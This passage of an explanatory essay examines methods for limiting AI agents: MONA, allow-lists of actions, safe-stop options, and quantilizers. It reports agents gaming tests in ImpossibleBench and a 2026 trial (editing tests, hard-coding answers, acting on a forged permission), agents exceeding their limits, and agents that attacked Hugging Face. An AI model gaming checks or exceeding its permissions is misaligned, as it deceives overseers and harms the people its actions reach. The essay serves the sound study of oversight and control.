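MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected answers. An agent may also try to make a bad step look good to whoever approves it. And an overseer who judges each step by itself can miss harm that comes from repetition. She will probably approve one honest, polite request to the sofa shop, and she might approve the other 4,999 for the same reason. To notice the harm, she would have to see how many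 requests came before and consider the staff's time.

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, because those systems could do only limited harm and the method would probably reduce performance somewhat. The break-in at Hugging Face makes that advice harder to defend for agents with network access.

### Permitted actions and forbidden ones

Listing permitted actions is a simpler way to limit an agent. The agent can't do anything the overseer leaves off the list, whereas with a list of forbidden actions it can do anything she forgets to include. For example, an overseer might let her booking agent open the restaurant's website, join the waiting list and phone up to three times. It then can't phone ten thousand times or book twelve spare tables elsewhere, even if she never thought of those possibilities.

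Such a list doesn't cover combinations of actions, such as the airline agent's upgrade, flight change and downgrade, each of which the policy allowed. A single broad permission can also make the other limits ineffective, since an agent that can run any command can do nearly anything its computer can. Something also has to enforce the list. Bouke examined 22 incidents in which agents exceeded their limits or tried to, and found that in 20 of them the environment let the forbidden action take effect.

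*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) shows that restricting a model's permissions can make it worse at legitimate work. It used coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, along with the ordinary versions of those tasks. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the models also did worse on the ordinary versions. Letting them read the tests but not change them restored their performance there. This worked especially well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mostly by editing tests, but other models could still hard-code answers to the test inputs.

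### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent that has run out of permitted strategies needs something else to do. Suppose that on an impossible task each attempt has a chance e of getting a result in a forbidden way and a chance g of ending with the agent stopping safely. If the attempts go on until one of these happens, the chance that the task ends badly is

e / (e + g).

With e and g both at 1%, the chance of a bad ending is one half. Raising g to 9% lowers it to 10%. Bouke, who derives this formula, also considers limiting the number of attempts. With e and g both at 1%, a limit of ten would keep the chance of a bad ending to about 9%, but it would also cut short some honest work. Only 26 of the 102 evaluations Bouke examined counted safe stopping as a separate outcome, so most of them can't show how well agents stop.

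ImpossibleBench shows how often models can cheat when there is an easy way to do it. Its harder version uses 349 real software bugs and adds a second copy of a test that requires a different answer, so no honest program can pass both. The models had instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop if they found a flawed one, but GPT-5 still cheated in 54% of tasks and o3 in 49%.

In those runs the models had to continue for a fixed number of turns and were told about each failure. The researchers then gave them a phrase to submit if they found an error in the task, which would end the run and flag it for a person. GPT-5's cheating rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the ordinary tasks. For these two OpenAI models, the option was much more effective than telling them to stop had been. It made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

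*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) reports a September 2026 trial of seven of these tasks on newer models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents could carry on, ask for clarification, refer the matter to a person, refuse or stop. Some read that another agent had edited the tests, with or without being punished, and others received a forged message permitting them to edit the tests. Across 202 usable runs, agents edited the protected tests only three times, each time after the forged message. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in two of seven runs with a full set of tools and in none of seven when it had to write out each change as a formal patch, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

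The models differed more in whether they told anyone. Under Zhang's strict instructions, Claude Fable referred the problem to a person in all 53 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about a quarter of its runs, excluding those with the forged message. Under ImpossibleBench's wording, which told agents to stop if a test was flawed, Claude Fable referred the problem to a person in only 6 of 28 runs, though it never edited the tests under either wording. An overseer who wants to hear about an impossible task should therefore ask for a report as well as telling the agent to stop.

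These results are encouraging, but Zhang's agents had an easier decision than most. The first message told them that the tests contradicted each other and that no change to the program could pass them all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to work out for themselves which tasks were impossible, and a way to stop doesn't help much if an agent still thinks its next attempt might succeed.

### Discoveries that caution would rule out

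The usual objection to all these methods is that they would also have ruled out some of the best solutions search has found. AlphaGo's move 37 was rated at 1 in 10,000, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would play it at most 1% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made the move difficult or impossible to learn, because its purpose surprised even experts. Few programmers would have approved the superoptimizer's first steps towards its sign function, either.

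One reply is that an agent can safely search without restriction where the specification is complete, as in Go. Farquhar and colleagues recommend MONA for tasks where people can't fully judge the outcome.

Another reply concerns what is at stake. Suppose the best-scoring unfamiliar strategy is welcome with probability w, when it brings a benefit B, and otherwise does harm H. Ruling it out is better on average whenever

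(1 − w) × H > w × B.

If nine in ten of the strategies overseers wouldn't consider are welcome, ruling them all out is worthwhile only if a harmful one does more than nine times as much harm as a welcome one does good. In Go, the worst result is a lost game, so it makes sense to allow surprising strategies. An agent that books restaurants can save its user an hour, but if it can also reach other people's computers, it could do harm thousands of times greater than that benefit.

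Cohen and colleagues concede more of the objection. They aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic" and "decently-superhuman", and say they have no way to reach the best possible performance. That would be enough for many tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does about as well as the best of 100 people's ideas, and few overseers have 100 people to ask. The argument is weaker for scientific research, where the important idea may be one that not even one person in a million would have tried.

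The loss also need not be permanent. Once Go players had seen move 37 and begun to use it, a base distribution drawn from their games would have made such moves more likely. But somebody had to play it first, and if every agent stayed close to human habits, there would be fewer of these discoveries.

An agent could instead ask its overseer before using an unfamiliar strategy. This doesn't rule the strategy out, but the overseer has to be able to judge it, and the spectators who took move 37 for a mistake would probably have said no. Playing on to the end settled whether the move was a mistake, and this was safe because it was only a game. An overseer who has a good simulation, or can run a small trial and undo it, can let the agent test the strategy that way before she decides.
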